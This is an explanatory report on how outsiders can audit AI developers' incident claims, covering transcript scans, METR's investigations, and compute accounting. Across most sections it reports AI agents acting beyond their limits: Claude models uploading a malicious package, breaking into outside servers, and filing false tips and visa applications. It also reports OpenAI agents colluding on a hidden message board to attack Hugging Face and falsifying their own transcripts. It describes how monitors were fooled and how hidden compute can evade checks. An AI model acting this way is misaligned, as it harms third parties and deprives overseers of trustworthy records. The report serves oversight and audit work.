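This search population was much better than July's, but Anthropic did not make clear exactly what it included. Anthropic described it as covering "many", rather than all, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It is also unclear how many of the transcripts held by outside testers were scanned. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic left that incident out of its September report and planned to assess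 the transcripts separately. It did not say whether they were among the 481 million. If they were not, the scan may also have left out other outside testers' transcripts.

The result also depends heavily on the filter, because Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that the filter set aside. Searching for addresses is sensible, since an agent that reaches a website usually leaves the address in its commands or their output. But the search could miss an address that appears only in a screenshot or in the part of a long output that the logging software cut off. It could also miss a software installation, because the command may contain only the software's name.

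Anthropic's account of the scan gives no results from a random sample of the set-aside transcripts. Even if reviewers had read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, up to about 470,000 incidents could remain at 95% confidence. Testing the filter on runs known to have reached the internet would be more useful, because these are much more common than serious incidents. For example, if reviewers found in network logs that 2,000 runs had connected to outside addresses, and the filter had flagged 1,900 of them, its recall for internet access would be about 95%.

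### What finding the same four incidents proves

The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a very small sample. Suppose the scan recognises each serious incident independently, with the same probability *r*. The probability of finding all four is then *r*⁴.

| True recall | Chance of finding all four known incidents |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
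| 47% | 5% |

Finding all four known incidents rules out only recall below about 47%, at 95% confidence. A scan that missed three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time. To show with the same confidence that recall was above 90%, the scan would have to find 29 known incidents without missing any.

Counting runs instead of incidents would make the result look stronger. The four incidents involved seven runs, and finding all seven would imply recall above about 65%. But four of the runs were attacks on the same company using largely the same method, so a scan that detected one would probably detect the others.

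The four incidents were not independent either. All came from capture-the-flag exercises by the same firm, with the same false statement about internet access. The January model left the test environment by the same network route as the model in one of the July incidents. If the four were so similar that the scan would find either all of them or none, they would count as a single trial, and the lower limit on recall would fall from 47% to 5%.

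Known incidents are also likely to be easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic had found three of the four within a day of starting to look, and it knew what all four looked like when it ran the wider scan. If an agent did something harmful during an ordinary office task and did not remark on it, the incident could be much harder to recognise. The scan's recall for all serious incidents could therefore be below 47%, even though it found every incident Anthropic already knew about.

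The check was still worth making because, if the scan had missed one of the four, Anthropic would have known that a store was missing, the filter was faulty or Claude had misjudged a transcript. Planting test transcripts would be a stronger check because Anthropic could use many more than four. Finding 50 out of 50 would put recall above about 94% for incidents of the kinds planted.

### Using Claude to review Claude

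Anthropic could not realistically have had people read all 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At one minute each, that would take about 153,000 hours, and one minute would be far too short for the four incidents, where each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A Claude model can review transcripts instead, but it may share the mistakes of the Claude models that produced them.

Anthropic found an example of this when it tested a separate tool, an offline monitor that reviews transcripts after a run and uses Claude Opus 4.8 for its first stage. Anthropic gave the monitor the transcript in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated, so the monitor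 treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor flagged the transcript because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A careful search would therefore review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and keep any transcript flagged in either review. This would roughly double the cost.

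The accuracy of a review also depends on how much of the transcript the reviewer sees. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in the PyPI incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in the results of only 1% of its actions. A reviewer that reads the whole transcript in order may also wrongly assume that the system isn't real, while one that sees only short extracts may miss an attack spread over many steps.

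None of this proves that the September scan made the same mistake, and it did find the PyPI incident. But in describing the scan, Anthropic did not identify which Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts or say whether the model read the reasoning in them. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify text for its wider analysis of the incidents. Its staff read the outputs that these models flagged, but could not check every classification.

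A model from another developer would probably make somewhat different mistakes. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a model with publicly available weights on its own machines. People could then read the transcripts the two models disagreed on, and a random sample of those both had passed, in case both models had made the same mistake.

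### The less severe cases reported in October

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on cases it considered less severe. According to the passage quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), most of these cases came from the review that had begun in July. Anthropic had extended its scanning to many more situations in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allowed internet access. It first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier ones and found none. It then searched for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites or systems in ways Anthropic did not intend.

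The most widely reported case was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved killing. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

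A search for broken rules might have missed this case. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. To recognise the problem, a reviewer had to consider what the form was for and who would read it.

In another case, PJ Media reported, citing a State Department official, that a Claude model had submitted 19 visa applications to the department's live website in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. The department processed none of them. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* instead dates the applications to May and August 2026. PJ Media's account is probably more reliable because it attributes its dates to the department. If HuffPost were right, Anthropic's tests would still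 have been sending false applications after its review of transcripts had begun.

#### Whether the September scan covered these cases

No source establishes whether the transcripts of the police tip and the visa applications were among the 481 million. Three explanations are consistent with Anthropic's September statement that it had found nothing else of similar severity:

- The scan did not include these transcripts, which would be a coverage failure.
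- It included them, but the filter or Claude failed to pick them out, which would be a detection failure.
- Claude picked them out and rated them below the level of severity that Anthropic was then looking for.

If the scan did include them, the last explanation seems the most likely, because tasks on real websites usually leave web addresses for the filter to find. That explanation also fits Anthropic's description of its search, with severe cases first and milder ones later. However, the October report covered more than tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work, and Anthropic's description of the September scan does not mention transcripts of that kind. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing which of the October cases the earlier scan covered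 and how Claude rated them.

#### Where to draw the line

A severity threshold can be a sensible way to prioritise urgent cases, but it also affects what "we found no others" means. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic ranks the October cases well below the earlier incidents, and says its view may change with further analysis. That ranking is defensible for the university case if severity means the harm done, but a count of every time a model ran unauthorised commands on a third party's server would have to include it.

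An investigator should ask for the definition of each severity level and the number of cases at each one, including cases the reviewers were unsure about. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it would report and when.

### Delays in finding and telling

The cases also differ in how long Anthropic took to find them and how soon afterwards it told the people affected. The table uses the State Department's dates for the visa applications.

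| Case | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in the July report | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Fourth incident | January 2026 | August or early September | By 10 September |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | 8 October |

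The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, 81 days in total. Better searching or live monitoring could have shortened the first 72 days. Only a faster decision to notify the police could have shortened the last nine, because Anthropic had already found the tip.

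Both delays could have mattered. Anthropic told the police that it ended the automated testing process when it discovered the tip, which suggests that the process had been able to continue for more than two months. The tip did no apparent harm, but Anthropic could not have been sure of that before contacting the police. The police had a copy in their records but recognised it only after Anthropic told them about it.

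The delay over the fourth incident is harder to judge. The 31 August post still referred to three incidents, although Anthropic had by then found the transcripts missing from the July scan. Anthropic has not disclosed the date it identified the fourth incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew about that incident when it published the post.

#### The case for disclosing in stages

Anthropic had good reason to act quickly in July. Its models had taken working passwords and users' data from real organisations that did not know about it, and waiting for a complete search would have left those organisations exposed for longer. Anthropic described the July report as its current understanding and promised to correct it.

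But the speed affected Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents as well as its search. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behaviour fits what their developer intends), partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided such strong claims, and concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. It could have notified the organisations just as quickly, published a list of the stores it had not yet searched, and left the explanation open.

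Anthropic also withheld most names from the October report, at the request of some of those affected, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The report mentioned cases in which Claude had got around a fee or an access restriction to obtain data. On 25 October, after Axios had reported one such case, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's aggregate voter counts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026). Withholding names protects websites that have not yet fixed their flaws, but also prevents outsiders from comparing Anthropic's list with the affected organisations' records. An auditor or regulator with a confidential copy could make that comparison without exposing the websites.

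## Working inside the company: on-site access, questionnaires and interviews

Outsiders can check a developer's account much more thoroughly if the developer gives them unpublished records and lets them question its staff. METR, a testing organisation, has worked this way with several companies since 2025. Unlike a regulator, it cannot compel anyone to answer, so it depends on what each company agrees to provide.

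### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research. After working on its review for about ten weeks, METR agreed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a review by the company's internal stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models.

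METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that the model had never deliberately underperformed in tests during training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this. Another was that Anthropic had not left out any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

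A general question like that can reveal facts the investigator didn't know to ask about. The answer also gives the investigator a specific statement to return to if an omission is discovered later. But an honest answer can still leave something out, as a sworn certificate can. METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders can't compare the answers with later events.

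#### A corrected answer

METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning. For example, if a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, which makes its transcripts less reliable as evidence. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report as a result.

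METR had asked for more detail in five areas, and this was the only one in which it reported a correction of this kind. METR chose areas it considered important, so one in five is not an error rate for the whole checklist. But the correction shows that a company may not check enough before it first answers, so an investigator should ask who prepared each answer and which records they consulted.

Asking further questions did not always allow METR to verify Anthropic's claims. For example, METR asked how Anthropic had estimated the increase in effective compute between models. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would be needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of training methods. Anthropic explained its method and shared some further details, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

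#### One interview

After reading the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Employees who had read the answers might simply repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call on Slack, its internal messaging system, for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR finished its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with Anthropic's answers.

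One interview is weak evidence that the answers were complete. Suppose one in five employees with relevant knowledge knows something that contradicts an answer. If METR chooses people at random and they speak frankly, one interview has a 20% chance of revealing the contradiction, and ten interviews have an 89% chance. If only one in 20 knows, ten interviews have a 40% chance. METR could improve these odds by choosing people whose jobs relate to the question.

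METR had also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its employees, presumably so that they could point out mistakes. This is a good idea, but it leaves fewer people to interview who haven't seen the answers. It would be better to hold the interviews first and circulate the answers afterwards.

#### Whistleblowing

Employees who report concerns can be especially helpful in finding records, because they may know of a team or file that nobody else has mentioned. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage risks.

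That answer covers only concerns that the company received and recognised as reports of non-compliance. An employee may have complained to a manager, told an outsider or resigned without telling anyone. Somebody may also have thought the report misleading without believing that it broke the policy. An investigator could ask how many safety concerns of any kind the company received and how it classified them. Giving current and former employees a private way to contact the investigator would also help, since people who distrust the company's reporting system are unlikely to come forward on its Slack.

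### Later reviews and questionnaires

METR used similar methods when it reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic provided the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). METR reviewed the original report and a revised version, and published both reviews with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026).

A reviewer who works with a company repeatedly may also have information from other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that some of its non-public evidence came from other collaborations with Anthropic. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit this information from its own report. Agreements should specify whether a reviewer can use what it learned on other projects. Otherwise, the reviewer may know about a gap but not be free to mention it.

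In early 2026 METR extended the approach to four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of the project, describes this information as answers to a detailed questionnaire.

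An investigator who asks several companies the same questions can check each company's answers against the others'. If three companies describe agents getting around their restrictions and the fourth reports no such cases, the investigator can ask how the fourth company searched for them. Readers of the public report can't easily make such comparisons, because METR tried not to draw attention to differences between the companies.

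METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, any company could withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any companies withdrew besides the four that stayed. METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

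A company may report no incidents because its monitoring missed them. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems by trying to defeat them. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An investigator who is told there were no incidents should ask whether anyone has tested the company's monitoring in this way.

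### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's most detailed investigation of a company's records followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents were meant to work separately on hacking exercises, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood, describes how they investigated the attack.

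OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period to start on 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to a system that the agents later used for the message board. It set the period to end on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators' transcripts supported the end date, but the agreement did not cover checking the start date.

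The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

#### How the dataset grew

The investigators planned to spend two days on site. When they arrived on 29 July, they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they received the full message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

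In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the records or how complete the set was. On 3 August they proposed collecting a broader set. They also offered to continue with what they had if the report explained what might be missing. OpenAI chose to continue, saying the complete records would take much longer to assemble.

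On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, OpenAI explained that it had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. The investigators then tested the set by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the transcripts for only three of those.

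This was a completeness test like those auditors use to find unrecorded debts, with the message board as the separate record. The sample was small, and three out of 15 gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 48%. OpenAI therefore repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The transcripts helped the investigators learn how the attack worked, but most of what the agents had done was outside the set of records they searched.

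OpenAI gave the investigators this result on 12 August and invited them back. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it selected transcripts using a much simpler rule, similar to one they had proposed. It supplied every transcript from the hacking exercises between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. For 93, they found the exact action that produced the message, and for six more they found only the agent responsible. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of it. With 100 messages, the 95% confidence intervals are about 86% to 97% for the share traceable to an exact action and 95% to almost 100% for the share traceable to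 an agent.

The broader set also let the investigators follow joint projects from one agent to another, which had been difficult when most of the authors were missing. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the broader set, but it might not have done so if the investigators had not measured what was missing and been prepared to report it.

#### What was still missing

Most of the transcripts were missing small parts. Technical resets had erased some of the agents' recent activity, and other transcripts ended too early. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those.

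The test of completeness and the rule for selecting the 1,196 transcripts both relied on the main message board, so both could miss an agent that communicated only through other channels. The investigators searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, but believed that these carried only a small minority of the messages. They also could not be sure that the board was intact, because OpenAI had copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much.

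Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so an investigator cannot rely on a transcript alone to establish what an agent did. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but could not rule out subtler ones. A hash can't detect changes made before it was computed, so investigators need a second record from a system that the agent cannot reach, such as a network log. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

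Reading the records was as difficult as obtaining them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Wijk and colleagues report that it overlooked a large amount of data for one early graph and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific evidence of this. They also used it to search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of its analysis of three of those kinds. By then, extra time would probably have helped them more than extra transcripts.

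#### The critics and METR's reply

Critics argued that three people with six days on site could not properly investigate an attack of this size. They objected most strongly to the dates and subjects that the agreement excluded. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn when OpenAI left these events out. Others argued that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

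Wijk and colleagues replied to some of these concerns in their report. They said that starting early, while a company is still investigating, is very valuable for outsiders, and that OpenAI had answered questions and shared data freely. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had affected their decisions about editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions on the seven questions.

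The critics are right that the report cannot show whether the attack was an isolated event, because even a perfect set of transcripts from 7 to 13 July would not show what agents had done in May. But if METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the attack. METR's decision to take part seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats its report as an investigation of everything OpenAI's agents did that summer.

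### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September METR signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The terms Anthropic announced are broader than OpenAI's in several respects.

| | OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned on site, six in the end | Eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend |
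| Transcripts | Virtually all from 7 to 13 July | Can include periods outside the incidents |
| Staff | Investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention it |
| Findings | Published on 26 August | None on METR's publication list by 23 November |

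Access to transcripts from other periods is probably the most important difference, because it lets METR look for earlier warnings and for incidents that Anthropic has not recognised. While preparing files for METR, Anthropic had already found the transcripts that its July scan missed. But Anthropic's summary does not make clear whether METR can search the company's storage itself or must ask for specific files.

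Eight weeks also gives METR much more time to interview people and check what they say. Anthropic must consent to any extension, but has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. If the eight weeks began when the two sides signed the agreement, they would have ended by late November. METR had published no findings as of 23 November, but this is weak evidence about what it found, because it may still have been investigating, writing or negotiating redactions.

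### Choosing records, interviewees and redactions

#### Who picks the records

A company can assemble an initial set of records quickly because it knows its own systems, but it will tend to choose records that fit its current understanding of what happened. It is better for the investigator to write the selection rule and the company to run it. The investigator can then test the result against a different set of records, as METR and Redwood did with the message board. The company should also disclose any matching records it withheld.

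Companies have good reasons to keep the records on their own premises. METR (2026) places information about internal incidents in the most sensitive of its four categories of data. Earlier that year, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers may also worry that the FTC will demand material they have shared with METR.

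Investigators who work on site have a harder time checking details after they leave. Wijk and colleagues wrote parts of their report elsewhere and could no longer check some details against the transcripts. Investigators should arrange a final visit after finishing a draft to verify quotations and follow up on late discoveries.

#### Who picks the interviewees

People who volunteer may be unusually willing to talk, but also unusually confident that the company has behaved well. People whom the company nominates are likely to be well informed and to know the company's explanation. METR and Redwood asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who were already investigating the attack. These researchers were the right people to explain how OpenAI had built the datasets, but they may all have made the same assumptions about what had happened.

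An investigator should also choose some interviewees from the company's data map and payroll, including the engineers who maintain the transcript stores and people who have recently left. For example, if an investigator asks a safety manager, a storage engineer and a former tester where the company keeps failed test runs, and only the former tester mentions a separate folder, the investigator has a new place to search. To make such answers more likely, the company should let the investigator hold interviews without managers present and keep interviewees' names confidential.

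#### Who may redact

Some redactions are clearly justified. In 2025 METR found that Anthropic had removed relatively little from its public risk report and had marked each removal where it occurred. The removed material could have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. METR also persuaded Anthropic to publish more about how it had compared Opus 4 with other models. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the text of METR's review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

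Redactions are more troubling when they hide evidence of how complete the records are. At OpenAI, the investigators first calculated that technical resets had erased about 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. They thought this was too high and estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was missing, but OpenAI removed their reasons from the public report. The lower figure may well be right, because it fits the results of tracing messages, but readers cannot check the adjustment.

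Wijk and colleagues state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This assurance is useful, but it comes from investigators who admit they wanted to keep companies willing to cooperate. It also covers only the conclusions they reached, and a detail that seemed unimportant to them might matter to someone investigating OpenAI's earlier incidents.

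A fairer agreement would let the company remove technical secrets but give the investigator the final say over how the report describes the scope, the records requested and refused, and the estimated completeness. If the company objected that these details were too sensitive to publish, the investigator could put them in a confidential version for a regulator.

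## Accounting for computing power

METR could not verify how Anthropic had estimated its models' effective compute, but a count of arithmetic operations is easier for outsiders to check. Large training runs need thousands of chips with a published top speed, and chip sellers, cloud providers and power companies keep records of what they supplied. An investigator can use this information to estimate how much computation a developer could have done in a given period, subtract what it declared, and ask what the rest was for.

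### The formula

Training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the number of chips × their peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and apply it to a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the training used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

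The number of chips and how long they ran are fairly easy to check, but utilisation, the share of peak speed they reached, is not. Chips rarely work at peak speed because they wait for data and for one another. The "GPU utilisation" counter in common monitoring software measures how much of the time a chip was busy, not how fast it worked, so it can show 100% during a job that reaches only 40% of peak speed. Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and roughly twice as many 8-bit ones, and the Commission counts an operation in either format the same. An investigator therefore needs to know which format each run used.

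The guidelines also allow developers to estimate compute from the model's design. For many large language models, compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) × the number of training tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would have needed about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the estimate from chip records is 3 × 10²⁶ for the same run, the developer may have overestimated utilisation, repeated part of the run after a failure, or understated the number of training tokens. This comparison is useless if the developer calculated utilisation from the parameters and tokens, because the two estimates would then always agree.

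### A worked balance

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and they reach 40% utilisation whenever they are working. If they never stopped, they would perform:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The developer has declared training runs that total 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Experiments, failed runs, inference (running finished models, for example to answer users) and idle time must account for the remaining 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

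This balance alone cannot exclude a large undeclared run. If utilisation was 38% or 42% rather than 40%, a relative error of 5%, the total changes by about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. To exclude a run of that size, the investigator would have to know utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points, even if every other figure were exact.

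The declared figures may also be wrong. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 2 × 10²⁶ may have used anything from 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁶, so the amount left to explain is between 0.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁶.

Investigators can avoid some of these errors by balancing chip-hours, which don't depend on utilisation. The developer might account for the cluster's 216 million available chip-hours as follows.

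| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 140 |
| Experiments | 30 |
| Inference | 25 |
| Idle time and maintenance | 9 |
| Failed runs | 8 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7.0 million chip-hours in 16-bit format, too many to fit into the 4 million unexplained hours. In 8-bit format it would take about 3.5 million and would fit.

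A larger weakness is that the developer chose the labels. Of the 30 million hours labelled as experiments, 7 million could belong to a hidden run, and the table would still add up. The investigator therefore has to look inside some of those jobs. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,250 chips for the whole 90 days, so it makes sense to start with all the largest jobs, then examine groups of smaller jobs that one team ran at the same time or one after another.

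### Reconciling the records

The developer controls some of the records needed for this balance, while outsiders have their own copies of others.

| Record | Who controls it | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | The developer | Each job's chips, times and user | Other clusters, jobs run outside the scheduler, and false labels |
| Cloud bill | The cloud provider, if the investigator gets it directly | Chip-hours rented by each account | The developer's own chips, and the purpose of the work |
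| Chip purchases | The seller has its own copy | How many chips the developer bought | Rented chips, and chips bought by an affiliate |
| Electricity use | The power company, if it owns the meter | Roughly how busy a site was | What the chips computed |

As in any completeness test, the investigator should start from outsiders' records. Suppose the seller's invoices show that the developer bought 108,000 H100s, but the developer's inventory lists only 100,000. The investigator finds 5,000 of the missing chips still boxed in a warehouse. The other 3,000 are in an affiliate's building, with a scheduler that nobody put on the data map. At 40% utilisation, those 3,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 98 days.

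For rented chips, the investigator should ask each cloud provider to search for accounts held by the developer, its subsidiaries and its contractors. A developer that trains only in its own data centres has no cloud bills, so the investigator must rely more on records of chip purchases and electricity use.

Electricity use is a good check on claims that chips were idle. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an idle A100, an older Nvidia chip rated for up to 400 watts, drew about 63 to 96 watts. If a developer claims that a third of its chips were idle for a month, but the site's electricity use hardly fell, the claim is probably false.

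Electricity use is a much weaker guide to how much computation the busy chips did. In the same experiments, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A dishonest developer could do its declared work using little energy and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. They also devised a schedule that could hide work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity.

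The strictest extra checks, which include re-running the declared work under observed conditions, reduced the worst case to 0.059. In the example above, the 100,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at full speed. If the same ratio applied to them, a developer could still hide a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the EU threshold, from the strictest checks. This estimate is rough because the measurements came from single A100s and the calculation deliberately assumes that everything favours the cheat.

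### What the EU counts as training

The rules also allow a developer to leave some computation out of its total. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They define training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the developer counts only the computation that directly changed the model's parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer counts the cumulative total, which should generally include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

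The cumulative total includes computation used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it merges existing models or starts from an existing model's weights, it must also count the computation used to train those models.

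The developer may leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations;
- exploratory research that improved the model only through what people learned from it;
- failed experiments in synthetic data whose results it discarded;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers;
- the training of a parent model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another;
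- repeated calculations that save memory.

These exclusions can leave most of the computing power out of a model's total. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 4 × 10²⁴ to generate private training data with it, and trains a smaller model on that data with 3 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's cumulative total is 7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, although the whole process took 8.7 × 10²⁵. If the developer released the parent, it would have to count the parent's training toward the parent's own total. If it kept the parent for internal research, it could argue that the Act's duties do not apply to the parent.

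Developers have a reasonable case for most of the exclusions. One parent model may have many successors, and counting its training for each would make their combined total much larger than the computation actually done. Developers can also object to counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, because teams generate far more data than they use and may not know which final model a sample went into.

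Some of the boundaries are still hard to check. Discarded samples count if the developer used others from the same batch, but a failed experiment does not, so the investigator has to find out whether anyone trained on any of the results. It helps to ask the developer for a list of everything it excluded, with the chip-hours and reason for each item. The list also accounts for part of the balance, since excluded work uses chips too.

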